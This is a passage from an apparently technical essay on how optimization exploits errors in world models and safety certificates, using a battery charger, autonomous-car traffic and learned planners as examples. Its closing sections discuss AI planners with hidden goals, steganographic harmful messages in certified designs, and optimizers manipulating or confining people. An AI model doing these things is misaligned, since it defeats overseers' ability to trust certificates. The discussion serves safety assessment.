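These margins depend on large errors being as rare as they are under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens to the goal when only a top fraction of candidates by the measure is kept and that fraction shrinks, for several combinations of goal and error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. Some of the cases involve power laws, under which very large values are far more common than under a normal distribution.

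| Goal | Error | Effect of harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Harmless. The expected goal keeps rising, though ever more slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Eventually useless. The expected goal levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Eventually harmful. The expected goal rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | Harmless. Among the top candidates, the measure follows the goal almost perfectly |
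| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail than the goal's | Eventually harmful. Among the top candidates, a higher reading goes with a lower goal |
| Exponential | Power law, with larger errors where the goal is low | Harmful. The expected goal falls to its lowest possible value |

In the normal case, if the noise has a tenth of the goal's standard deviation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that a search can keep as few as one candidate in $5 \times 10^{21}$ before the measure loses its value. For heavier tails, they suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the goal's can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, that would mean keeping at least the top 49%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

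The harm can also set in late. In one of their examples with two power laws, it appears only when the search keeps about one candidate in four million, so a developer who had tried a million candidates would have seen no sign of it.

Dependence between goal and error can matter as much as the error's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger. In the last case in the table, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the goal collapses faster when the error's tail is thinner. With normal distributions, they found that dependence does not cause this collapse as long as the goal varies more than the error.

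All these results concern a score that the optimizer pushes as high as it can. A certificate only has to pass, so the average safety of the selected schedules matters less than the chance that the chosen one has an error larger than the margin. That chance depends directly on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the charger's errors again had a standard deviation of 1 °C but followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. The margin that protects against the worst of 1,000 errors, at the same 0.13% risk, would rise from 4.7 °C to 54 °C. The coolant is 35 °C below the limit, so no schedule could pass. A few dozen test charges might not be enough to distinguish the two distributions.

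Unlike the developers of general-purpose AI that *Take Goodhart Seriously* discusses, the engineers can measure their errors with a thermometer. But they would still have to test about a million schedules to observe errors that occur in one schedule out of a million.

Physical laws can limit the size of an error where data are lacking. If the coolant removed no heat, a constant 178 amperes would bring a cell to 69.9 °C instead of the predicted 59.8 °C. A wrong cooling rate therefore cannot cause an error of more than about 10 °C for that schedule, provided the heating term is right and the coolant never gets warmer than the cells. A fixed margin is enough to cover an error with a hard limit like this, however long the search runs.

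### Relations that break when the plan acts on them

A causal error can occur without noise or a large number of candidates. Suppose the battery has a single thermometer, on a cell near the coolant inlet. In every logged session the coolant flowed evenly past all the cells, and in separate checks the hottest cell was within a degree of the thermometer's reading. The engineers therefore used one variable in the model for both the reading and the hottest cell's temperature.

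A new charger can also control the valves that divide the coolant. The optimizer finds a schedule that cools the cells near the thermometer at 1 watt per degree and the far ones at 0.5, instead of 0.75 for both. At a constant 177 amperes, the model predicts a peak of 56.9 °C and the thermometer reads the same, but the far cells reach 62.5 °C. With even cooling, the 57 °C limit would have allowed only 166 amperes, so diverting the coolant shortens charging by 47 seconds. The equation was accurate for the cell with the thermometer, the current stayed within the logged range, and the 3 °C margin did not help.

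The logs could answer only the first of these two questions:

$$P(\text{hottest cell} > 60 \mid \text{thermometer reads } 57) \qquad P(\text{hottest cell} > 60 \mid do(\text{schedule}))$$

The first is the probability that a cell was too hot in sessions where the thermometer happened to read 57 °C. The second is the probability that a cell is too hot when someone imposes the schedule, and $do$ is the standard notation for such an intervention. The first probability is close to zero and the second is close to one. More sessions in which the cooling was even would only confirm the first.

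Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which an intervention can break a correlation. It can act on the measure itself, as the valves do when they cool the thermometer and leave the far cells hot. It can also act on something between the goal and the measure. If heat reached the thermometer through a metal plate, cooling the plate would have the same result. Finally, it can act on a shared cause. For example, scores on two tests may correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, a student's score on one test will probably be a worse predictor of their score on the other.

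Understanding the original relation correctly does not prevent the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. The model may be exactly right about undisturbed wind, but building many windmills slows the wind. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi similarly conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that, in machine learning, training a model without considering the causal structure behind its data can separate the measure from the goal.

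### People who respond to the plan

Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Past data showed low unemployment when inflation was high, and some economists took this for a trade-off that governments could use. But people set wages and prices partly according to the policy they expect, so a government that deliberately raised inflation would change the behaviour that had produced the pattern. Lucas argued that a model could forecast well under existing policy and still provide no useful information about the effects of a new one. An assessor should likewise not assume that a world model with a good forecasting record will correctly predict the effects of a plan that affects people who can notice it.

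Drivers seem to behave differently around autonomous cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 lane changes in front of Waymo's autonomous cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers in the same traffic. Drivers cut in at a median distance of 7.58 metres ahead of the autonomous cars and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. They also cut in at higher speeds ahead of the autonomous cars, but most of the difference in distance remained when comparing cars at similar speeds. A model fitted to traffic among humans would therefore overestimate the typical distance. It would also overestimate the share of very close cut-ins, since only 9.1% of those ahead of the autonomous cars were closer than 5 metres, compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers.

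This evidence has weaknesses because drivers were not randomly assigned to meet one kind of car or the other, and the recordings may be inaccurate. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same Waymo data but presented their work as a study of method because of known inaccuracies. In one earlier field experiment they review, with 18 participants, drivers accepted smaller gaps around an autonomous car but did not follow it any differently. In another, drivers behaved differently only when they could see that the car was autonomous. But Zhang, Masoud and Masoud, in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, used recordings from Lyft's test cars and found that drivers kept shorter and less variable time gaps behind an autonomous car.

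A separate model of "drivers near autonomous cars" would not be enough either. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) reports a driving-simulator study in which people drove differently depending on whether the autonomous car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. If the plan is the car's policy, the drivers' behaviour depends on the plan that the proof is about.

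Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this dependence a mathematical form. Their first example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and evaluate the model on the data it brings about:

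$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $Z$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, split this quantity into two parts. Let $\phi$ be the model in use when the data came in, and write $R(\theta, D)$ for the average loss of $\theta$ on data from $D$. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = R(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[R(\theta, D(\theta)) - R(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

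Existing data are enough to estimate the first term. The bracketed term depends on how people will respond to the new model, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that existing data generally contain no information about that response. For a safety proof, $\phi$ is the old policy and $\theta$ is the new plan. If the engineers fitted their world model of drivers to data collected under the old policy, the proof leaves out the bracketed term.

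The usual remedy is to deploy the model, collect new data and fit again. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which this process converges. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, $\beta$ an upper bound on how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to shifted data, and $\gamma$ a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a stable point by at most that ratio, where a stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment generates.

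Whether a larger safety buffer can make up for drivers' response to it depends on how strong that response is. Alhuraish and colleagues advise autonomous cars to keep an extra buffer of at least 2 metres. Suppose that other drivers cut in 0.5 metres closer for every metre of buffer (an invented figure). A 2-metre buffer then gives only 1 metre of extra space. Adding the missing metre still leaves the car half a metre short, and repeating the correction brings the total buffer towards 4 metres, which is enough. If drivers came a full metre closer for every metre of buffer, no buffer would be enough.

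A stable point is weak evidence of safety. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the model never receives data that contradict it. The theorem concerns average loss, but a certificate must also cover rare outcomes. In every round before the last, the car drives on the road using a model that is still wrong about the drivers around it.

Feedback can also make selection more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose users come to like what it shows them, and evaluated 100,000 versions of it with a measure that underestimated this influence. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure (61,099) scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539 on the goal.

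### Leaving human behaviour undetermined

For plans produced by very powerful AI systems, Dalrymple has proposed making as few predictions about people as possible. The proposal would penalize a plan for making the world diverge from a baseline in which no powerful AI acts. On its own, this penalty would give the optimizer a reason to control people, because it is easier to keep the world close to the baseline if people behave as the model predicts.

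Dalrymple would remove the reason to persuade people by leaving human behaviour largely undetermined in the world model. The model would allow many possible decisions without assigning them probabilities, and a plan's score would depend on the worst of them. Persuading someone would then not improve the score, because the model would also allow the person to ignore it. Dalrymple expects that leaving people alone would become the most effective way to limit the penalty.

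A proof that a plan is safe whatever people do still holds when the plan changes what they do. But few plans are safe whatever people do. Nobody can prove a car safe among drivers who may ram it on purpose, so engineers have to exclude some behaviour, and each exclusion is an assumption that the plan could make false. In Alhuraish and colleagues' data, an assumption that nobody cuts in closer than 5 metres would have been false for 9.1% of the cut-ins ahead of autonomous cars.

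A commenter on Dalrymple's proposal asked how to define divergence, and how uncertainty about people would keep an AI from interfering with them while still letting it do its job. Anything useful that a powerful AI does will change the future in countless small ways, and the penalty would have to allow all these changes while still ruling out propaganda. The definition also matters for physical force. If a plan's score depends on the worst that people could do, locking them up might improve the score, because they could then do less.

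Another commenter suggested calculating the score as if people behaved as they do in the baseline, whatever the plan does, so that the optimizer could not improve the score by influencing them. But a safety proof in that altered model would assume that people never respond to the plan, which is the original error. Dalrymple agreed with another comment that the mathematics for this kind of uncertainty was unfinished, and gave the overall approach about a 30% chance of working in time.

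### Tests for an assessor

To check for the regressional effect, an assessor can start by asking how many candidates the search covered, including those from runs the developers abandoned, and how much the candidates differed. From the answers, the assessor can roughly estimate the number of independent errors and therefore a minimum margin.

The most direct test is to run the winning schedule on cells with accurate thermometers, along with twenty schedules picked at random from those that passed the checker. The thermometers have errors too, but those errors didn't influence which schedule won. If the random schedules match their predictions on average and the winner runs 2 °C hotter than predicted, the search has probably selected for errors in the model.

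If running the winner is too dangerous, the engineers can fit the equation to half of the logs, let the optimizer search with it, and evaluate the winner with an equation fitted to the other half. This reveals errors that come from noisy or scarce data, but misses any error in the form of the equation, because both fits use the same form. There are also statistical corrections, such as the confidence intervals in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021), which remain valid for an option chosen because it looked best.

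To learn about the tail of the error distribution, the assessor can have the search repeated several times each with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 independent candidates, and measure the winners' errors. Under the normal distribution used above, the largest error among all the candidates averages 2.5, 3.2 and 3.9 °C respectively. Under the heavy-tailed alternative, it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in candidates. The winners' errors will usually be smaller than these maximums because the search selects for speed, but if they grow rapidly, that is a reason to reject any margin based on a normal distribution.

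To check for causal errors, the assessor should find out what set each of the plan's controlled variables when the logs were recorded, and which fitted numbers could depend on that. In the logs, the old charger always divided the coolant evenly, so any relation between the thermometer and the far cells needs a new test once the plan controls the valves. Checking that the current and the thermometer reading are within their logged ranges would not reveal the problem.

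The best test is a randomized one. The engineers can set the valves on a test battery at random, with thermometers on the far cells, and check whether the hottest cell's temperature still tracks the single thermometer's reading. To test how drivers respond, they can randomly assign different policies to a car, first in a simulator and then on a few supervised trips. They should include the policy they want to certify, since the response to one policy may not predict the response to another. They should also repeat the trips after drivers have had time to get used to the car, because drivers may need several encounters with a car that always yields before they start taking advantage of it.

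## Checking whether the plan leaves the region where the model holds

The tests for regressional and causal errors relied on the charger staying at or below 180 amperes. The optimizer's original top-scoring plan starts at 233 amperes and stays above 180 for 344 seconds, about half of the charge. Optimizing for speed leads to currents above 180 amperes even if the equation has no errors in the tested range, because higher currents charge faster.

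### A missing term or a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal effect into two forms. In model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere, but people use a simplified version that is accurate only near their data. For example, someone may fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. Suppose the real heating of a cell at current $I$, in watts, is

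$$0.001955\,I^2 + 2\times 10^{-9}\,I^4$$

while the engineers' equation has only the term $0.002\,I^2$. Both give 45 watts at 150 amperes. The equation underestimates the heating by 0.6 watts at 180 amperes, 3.5 watts at 233 and 12 watts at 300.

In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some point $a$. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal $G$ in terms of the measure $M$ as

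$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

For example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct within that layer fails above it.

A charger can cross a similar boundary. At a high enough current, lithium reaches the electrode faster than the electrode can absorb it. Some of the lithium then forms metal on the surface, and this metal can react with the surrounding liquid. Suppose these reactions release 20 watts whenever the current is above 200 amperes, and nothing otherwise. The winning schedule spends 204 seconds above 200 amperes, so its real peak is 62.4 °C instead of the predicted 59.8 °C. Charging at a constant 178 amperes doesn't trigger these reactions, so its peak temperature is unchanged.

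The engineers might notice a missing term from measurements within the tested range. The error is already 0.6 watts at 180 amperes and growing, so accurate measurements would reveal the trend. A change of regime wouldn't show up in those measurements, because the equation could be exactly right up to 200 amperes. To predict or detect the change, the engineers would have to know the chemistry or test cells above that current.

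### When a plan favours rarely tested conditions

A plan can also run into trouble without leaving the data, by spending most of its time in conditions that the tests seldom covered. Let $d_{\text{test}}(s,a)$ be the share of test steps in state $s$ with action $a$, let $d_{\text{plan}}(s,a)$ be the share under the plan, and let $e(s,a)$ again be the probability that the model is wrong there. If the plan visits no combination more than $C$ times as often as the tests did, then

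$$\sum_{s,a} d_{\text{plan}}(s,a)\,e(s,a) \;\le\; C \sum_{s,a} d_{\text{test}}(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

The average error under the plan can be up to $C$ times the average in the tests. It reaches that limit if all the errors occur in the conditions whose probability, relative to the tests, the plan raises by the largest factor.

A large $C$ does not take an exotic plan. If only 1% of the logged steps were between 175 and 180 amperes, a schedule that stays at 178 visits that band 100 times as often as the logs did. An average error of 0.00001 per step could then become 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the error bound from the framework paper falls from

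$$(1-0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.99 \quad\text{to}\quad (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Even 0.37 is optimistic, because an average error rate guarantees only $1-n\epsilon$, which is zero here. For example, the model might always be wrong in a condition that the plan meets exactly once.

The tests never visited half the steps of the schedule that starts at 233 amperes, so no finite $C$ exists for it and the inequality gives no limit. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) accordingly defines a model's risk as its average error under deployment conditions rather than training conditions.

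Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a bound that needs only the spread of the errors. If the errors of $N$ candidates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the error of the one that the search selects can differ from the average error by at most

$$\sigma_e \sqrt{N-1}$$

With 1,000 schedules and a standard deviation of 1 °C, the limit is 31.6 °C, about ten times the 3.2 °C expected under a normal distribution. The error reaches this limit only if almost all of it falls on the selected schedule, which can happen when that schedule enters an untested regime and the other 999 do not.

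The length of the plan matters too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* measures model error by $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real process give to any set of next states, taken over all states and actions. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let $H$ be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. If

$$H < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

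then no two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in one direction in the model and by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other direction in reality. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a $\delta$ of 0.00001 allows a horizon of 100 steps, and a $\delta$ of 0.001 allows only 10. The square root arises because a longer plan has more chances of an error, and each error can also spoil more of the steps that follow.

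### Proving that the plan stays in the region

All these calculations depend on how often the model is wrong. A different argument blocks the extremal effect completely, provided that the model is sound throughout a region $D$ of states. Write $\pi(s)$ for the plan's action in state $s$, $f(s,a)$ for the real next state, and $M(s,a)$ for the set of next states that the model allows. The argument has three premises:

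1. The starting state $s_0$ lies in $D$.
2. For every $s$ in $D$, the real next state $f(s,\pi(s))$ is in $M(s,\pi(s))$.
3. For every $s$ in $D$, all of $M(s,\pi(s))$ lies in $D$.

From any state in $D$, the real next state is among those the model allows, and all of those are in $D$. Since the system starts in $D$, by induction it is still there after any number of steps. If every state in $D$ also meets the safety specification, the real run is safe.

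The proof that the system stays inside $D$ uses the model only at states in $D$, where the second premise already guarantees that the model is sound. The argument is therefore not circular, and the model's predictions outside $D$ don't affect it, however wrong they are.

A charging rule can meet all three premises. The charger applies 178 amperes, checks every cell once a second, and drops to 105 amperes for the rest of the charge as soon as one cell reaches 58 °C. Suppose the engineers know that, at these two currents, the real heating is always within 5% of the equation's value, and that the cooling rate is correct. Their model allows every amount of heating within that 5%. Let $D$ contain all temperatures from 25 to 58.1 °C. The cells start at 25 °C. At 178 amperes, a cell warms by at most 0.07 °C in a second, so it cannot pass 58.1 °C before the charger reacts. At 58 °C and 105 amperes,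 a cell gains at most 23.2 watts of heat and loses 24.8, so it cools. The charge takes about 741 seconds, 33 more than at a constant 178 amperes.

This result holds however many rules of this kind an optimizer tries. The second premise covers every state in $D$, including any that the optimizer would pick because the model is least accurate there. Every rule with a valid proof of the third premise would therefore stay in $D$, as long as the second premise also holds for the currents that the rule uses.

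The third premise comes from Dalrymple and colleagues' advice that the specification should require staying within the domain where the theories are accurate. They consider current physics completely accurate in some domains, since the effects of quantum gravity, for example, appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. The second premise corresponds to their definition of a sound abstraction. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must allow a move between the simplified versions of those states, though it may allow other moves too.

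The checker has to apply the clause at every step. If it only required the final state to lie in $D$, it could accept a plan that leaves $D$ because the model, which is no longer reliable there, predicts that the plan comes back.

### Where the induction fails

The second premise is about every state in $D$, but tests cover only some of them. Even if the model is sound in 99.999% of the test steps, the induction breaks at the first exception. The system may then leave $D$, and the proof doesn't limit what happens next or guarantee that the system returns.

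Engineers can extend test results to the states between the tested ones if they know how quickly the model's error can change. Suppose they test a cell every 5 amperes and find errors of at most 1 watt, and physics limits the change in the error to 0.2 watts per ampere. Every current in the range is within 2.5 amperes of a tested one, so the error is at most 1.5 watts everywhere. A change of regime between two tested currents could break the assumed limit, so engineers have to derive the limit from knowledge of the cell, not from the smoothness of the fitted curve.

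The induction can also fail because of a variable that $D$ leaves out. The charger's region is a range of temperatures, so it doesn't include how full the cell is, how old it is or how fast the coolant flows. Many different real situations therefore correspond to the same point in $D$, and the model has to be sound for all of them. For example, metallic lithium forms more easily in a nearly full cell. If the logs contain 178 amperes only from the first half of each charge, the model may be wrong about 178 amperes at 75% charge, even though the logs cover both the current and the temperature.

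The plan can even change the omitted variable. Fast charging ages a cell, which raises its resistance. Once the resistance is 20% above the fitted value, 105 amperes produces 26.5 watts at 58 °C, more than the coolant removes, and the cell keeps warming. At that moment, the rule would still place the cell in $D$.

Zou (2026) similarly argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned models predict well but often leave out the operational assumptions and limits behind a safety claim. Zou's example is a car validated for certain levels of visibility and sensor quality. If the model does not represent visibility, no proof in that model can show that the car stays within the validated conditions.

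### Optimal controllers with no stability margin

Control engineers discovered in the 1970s that a proof of optimal performance can depend on an almost perfect model. They had a standard method for designing the best controller for a linear system with random disturbances and noisy measurements. The resulting controller is always stable in the model. If it can measure the whole state exactly, it also stays stable in practice as long as the real actuator is at least half as strong as modelled. John Doyle showed in a 1978 paper that no such tolerance is guaranteed, however small, when the measurements are noisy.

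Doyle's counterexample is a system with two state variables. Let $m$ be the actuator's real strength divided by its modelled strength, $q$ the penalty on deviations from the target, and $\sigma$ the strength of the disturbances. The closed loop can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

When $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 60, $f$ and $d$ are both 10, and an actuator 2% stronger than modelled makes the system unstable. The tolerance shrinks towards zero as the designer raises $q$ and $\sigma$.

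This is only partly an extremal effect, because the model can fail without the system entering an unusual state. The actuator is 2% stronger than modeled everywhere, an error most controllers would cope with. But this controller becomes extreme as the designer raises the two settings, reacting more and more strongly until the otherwise harmless error makes the system unstable. Checking only whether the system stays within a region of states would therefore have missed the problem. A sound model that allowed for an actuator up to 5% stronger or weaker than expected would have caught it, because nobody could prove this controller stable in that model.

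### Experiments with learned world models

*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, gives a clear early case of a plan exploiting a learned world model. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a video game. When the network's predictions were least random, the agent scored 2,086 in the network but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 scored by random play. It had found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. With more randomness, it scored 918 in the network but 1,092 in the real game. Still more randomness lowered the real score.

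Randomness made it harder for the agent to depend on a single quirk of the network, but it does not ensure that a model is sound, because some errors are present in every random version.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. Tian and colleagues used published world models that predict features of future camera images. They tested planners that search for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image. One common planner of this kind, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences in each round, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from around those. After every round, Tian and colleagues executed the planner's current plan in the simulator, which stood in for the real world.

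In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the usual 30, and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. By round 30, it no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. On every problem where the comparison was possible, the failing plan had a shorter predicted distance to the goal than the successful plan it replaced.

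Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. With more search, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. More search in an imperfect model often does little harm, but the plans that had gone wrong could not be identified from the model's own predictions. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of good plans from bad ones, the predicted distance scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a block. The predicted end states of nearly all the failed plans were also as close to the training data as real images are.

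This last result limits the induction argument, because a proof that every allowed state lies in $D$ shows that the real state does too only if the model is sound. If a learned model is not sound, its predicted states can all look familiar while the real state is outside $D$. An assessor should therefore not accept familiar-looking predictions as evidence that a plan stays in $D$.

Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the share on Cube stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions there had been out of range. The planner had combined familiar actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The region $D$ has to describe combinations of states and actions, because separate ranges for the variables can allow many combinations that nobody tested.

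Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the data. The agent in the training images moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual accuracy test missed the defect. Within 30 rounds of search, the planner exploited the conflict by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers corrected the positions and continued training, the share of lost problems fell to 5% and the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

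Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, explain why more search sometimes helps. They took tasks with a known solution and, whenever the planner failed, had the model score that solution. They counted the failure as a search error if the solution scored higher than every plan the planner had tried, and as a model error if one of those plans scored higher. On PushT, in which a robot pushes a block into position, 29 of 34 failures with the model DINO-WM were search errors. In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures were model errors.

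In the terms used for the charger, Metaworld had a good specification and a bad world model. The distance to the goal separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when measured on the images the simulator produced, but 0.54 when measured on the model's predictions of those images.

In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) changed the effort at one planning decision and kept the later ones fixed. The table compares the results of all three studies.

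| Study | Task and model | Change in the search | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Wall, DINO-WM | From 11 rounds to 30 | 56% to 39% |
| Tian and colleagues | Cube, LeWM | From the best round to 30 | 68% to 64% |
| Tian and colleagues | TwoRoom (a second door task), LeWM | From the best round to 30 | 80% to 77% |
| Jia and colleagues | PushT, DINO-WM | Four times as many candidates | 62 to 70 of 96 |
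| Jia and colleagues | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Four times as many candidates | 45 to 43 of 112 |
| Jia and colleagues | Metaworld, JEPA-WM | Four times as many candidates | 27 to 34 of 112 |
| Chen | PushT, LeWM | From 4 updates to 12 | 9 to 7 of 16 |

Only the fall on Wall is large. Comparing the last round with the best one also exaggerates the harm, because nobody knows the best round in advance. When Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point on separate problems, stopping early still gave 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube, but no advantage on TwoRoom. The changes in Metaworld could be due to chance, and Chen's two lost successes both come from the same scene. Another Metaworld result is more worrying for a safety proof: the larger search with DINO-WM improved the predictions on 108 of 112 tasks but did not improve the real results on average.

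Jia and colleagues also tested the effect of model quality by storing the model's numbers with less precision while keeping the PushT tasks and the planner the same. The model was at fault in 22% of the planner's failures with DINO-WM at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. A planner that began its search from recorded demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new episodes with the full-precision model, 44 at 5 bits and none at 3 bits. This is good evidence that the size of the model's errors, and not just the type of task, determines whether a search exploits them.

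The planning method also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied a planner that follows the slope of the predicted distance instead of sampling. In a maze task, its plans kept improving in the model but hardly improved in the simulator. The cross-entropy method, which samples, showed almost no such gap, and Tian and colleagues found that it lost no problems in the same maze. But its losses on Wall show that sampling does not always protect against this.

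To collect data wherever the planner went, Agrawal and colleagues ran the slope-following planner's plans in the simulator and trained the model on the results. The success rate rose from 68% to 88% in the maze but stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall, and the gap between model and simulator did not shrink. Training on small worst-case changes to the original data worked better, with success rates of 98% in the maze, 92% on PushT and 96% on Wall. The engineers should therefore not assume that a few test charges at 233 amperes would be enough, because running the optimizer on the refitted equation could produce another schedule that the tests did not cover.

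A low success rate alone does not prove that the planner exploited the model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead and never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning from real observations raised the success rate only to 30%, because the planner was still comparing short predictions with a distant target.

*WoVR* (2026) describes how errors in long simulated runs can produce false successes, which training then reinforces. Learned models can still be useful despite such errors. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a robot policy inside a learned model raised its average success in a standard simulator from 48.7% to 56.8%, and to 63.7% when they gave less weight to unreliable predictions. A better average is enough for a robot that may fail and try again, but a certificate has to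 be right about the particular plan.

A planner can exploit errors in a learned specification even when the world model is correct. In most of Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the planner used the true simulator, and the error was in a score learned from human preferences. One researcher compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, and 97.6% of the comparisons in which they chose a winner agreed with the true ranking. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with a gentle search, but in none of the 20 runs with a hard search. If a safety specification contains learned parts, an assessor also has to check where those parts are valid.

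### Testing a particular plan

An assessor can first compare every step of the plan with the nearest tested conditions, on all variables at once. For the charger, the variables would include current, temperature, charge level, cell age and coolant flow. This comparison shows which steps have no tests nearby and gives a rough value of $C$ for the rest. The developers should then prove that the plan stays in the tested region, or explain why the model is sound outside it. For each variable that the region omits, they should either add it or show that the model holds for all its realistic values.

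Tests inside the region where the model holds don't reveal a change of regime beyond it, so the engineers should also test some cells just past the edge, at 190, 200 and 210 amperes. If the heating jumps at 200 amperes, a limit of 180 leaves little margin for a charger that delivers slightly more current than it should. They should repeat these tests with cold cells and nearly full ones, because the boundary may lie at a lower current for those cells.

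The method Tian and colleagues used on planners also works for certificates. The developers save the best certified schedule from each stage of the search and run them all on test cells behind a blast shield. If the schedules keep getting faster while their real peak temperatures rise further above the predicted ones, the search is exploiting the model, and the final schedule is probably the worst affected. Tian and colleagues suggest about 50 problems are enough for a first check of a planner. The test can expose a bad model, but a good result covers only the schedules the search has produced so far, so the developers have to repeat the test whenever they search longer or switch to a stronger optimizer.

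## Checking who or what is searching for the model's errors

Tests on saved schedules are informative only if nobody chose the schedules with the tests in mind. A supplier who knows which tests the engineers will run can submit harmless schedules for testing and a harmful one later, which is the adversarial Goodhart effect. To judge the risk, an assessor has to find out who or what helped choose the schedule, what they knew about the real battery, and how much choice they had.

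### Three sources of pressure

Outsiders are the most familiar group that might search for the model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect people, and other AIs, to actively try to break the safety measures of AI systems. Their framework makes this somewhat easier because it calls for world models that outside experts can read, and attackers may get to read them too. An outsider with enough access could also change the model. Dalrymple, posting online as davidad, proposes leaving human behaviour undetermined in the model, and gives the example of someone replacing that part with a detailed account of how human nervous systems respond to language. The search for a policy might then return one that manipulates people.

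The planner may also have a goal that nobody gave it. An AI that produces charging schedules could pick, from all the schedules that pass the checker, the one that best serves that goal. In another comment, davidad concedes that a "truly malicious" system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then prove that the design meets the specification.

Finally, pressure can come from an untrusted search with no known purpose beyond finding a plan and a certificate. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, summarizing an early version of Dalrymple's plan, listed this among its obvious difficulties: "something that can find that policy is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". Soares added that such a theorem would still be worth having, even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary. Searches of this kind are now central to the British programme.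 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write software and designs, with proofs, much faster than anyone has before. Such a search can exploit any flaw that makes a certificate easier to obtain, including a bug in the proof checker.

| Source | What it knows | What an assessor should find out |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | The published model, and perhaps facts the engineers lack | Who supplied the data, the parts and the plans, and what they gain if the certificate is wrong |
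| A planner with its own goal | Whatever it learned in training | How many certified plans it could choose from, and what it knows about the world beyond the model |
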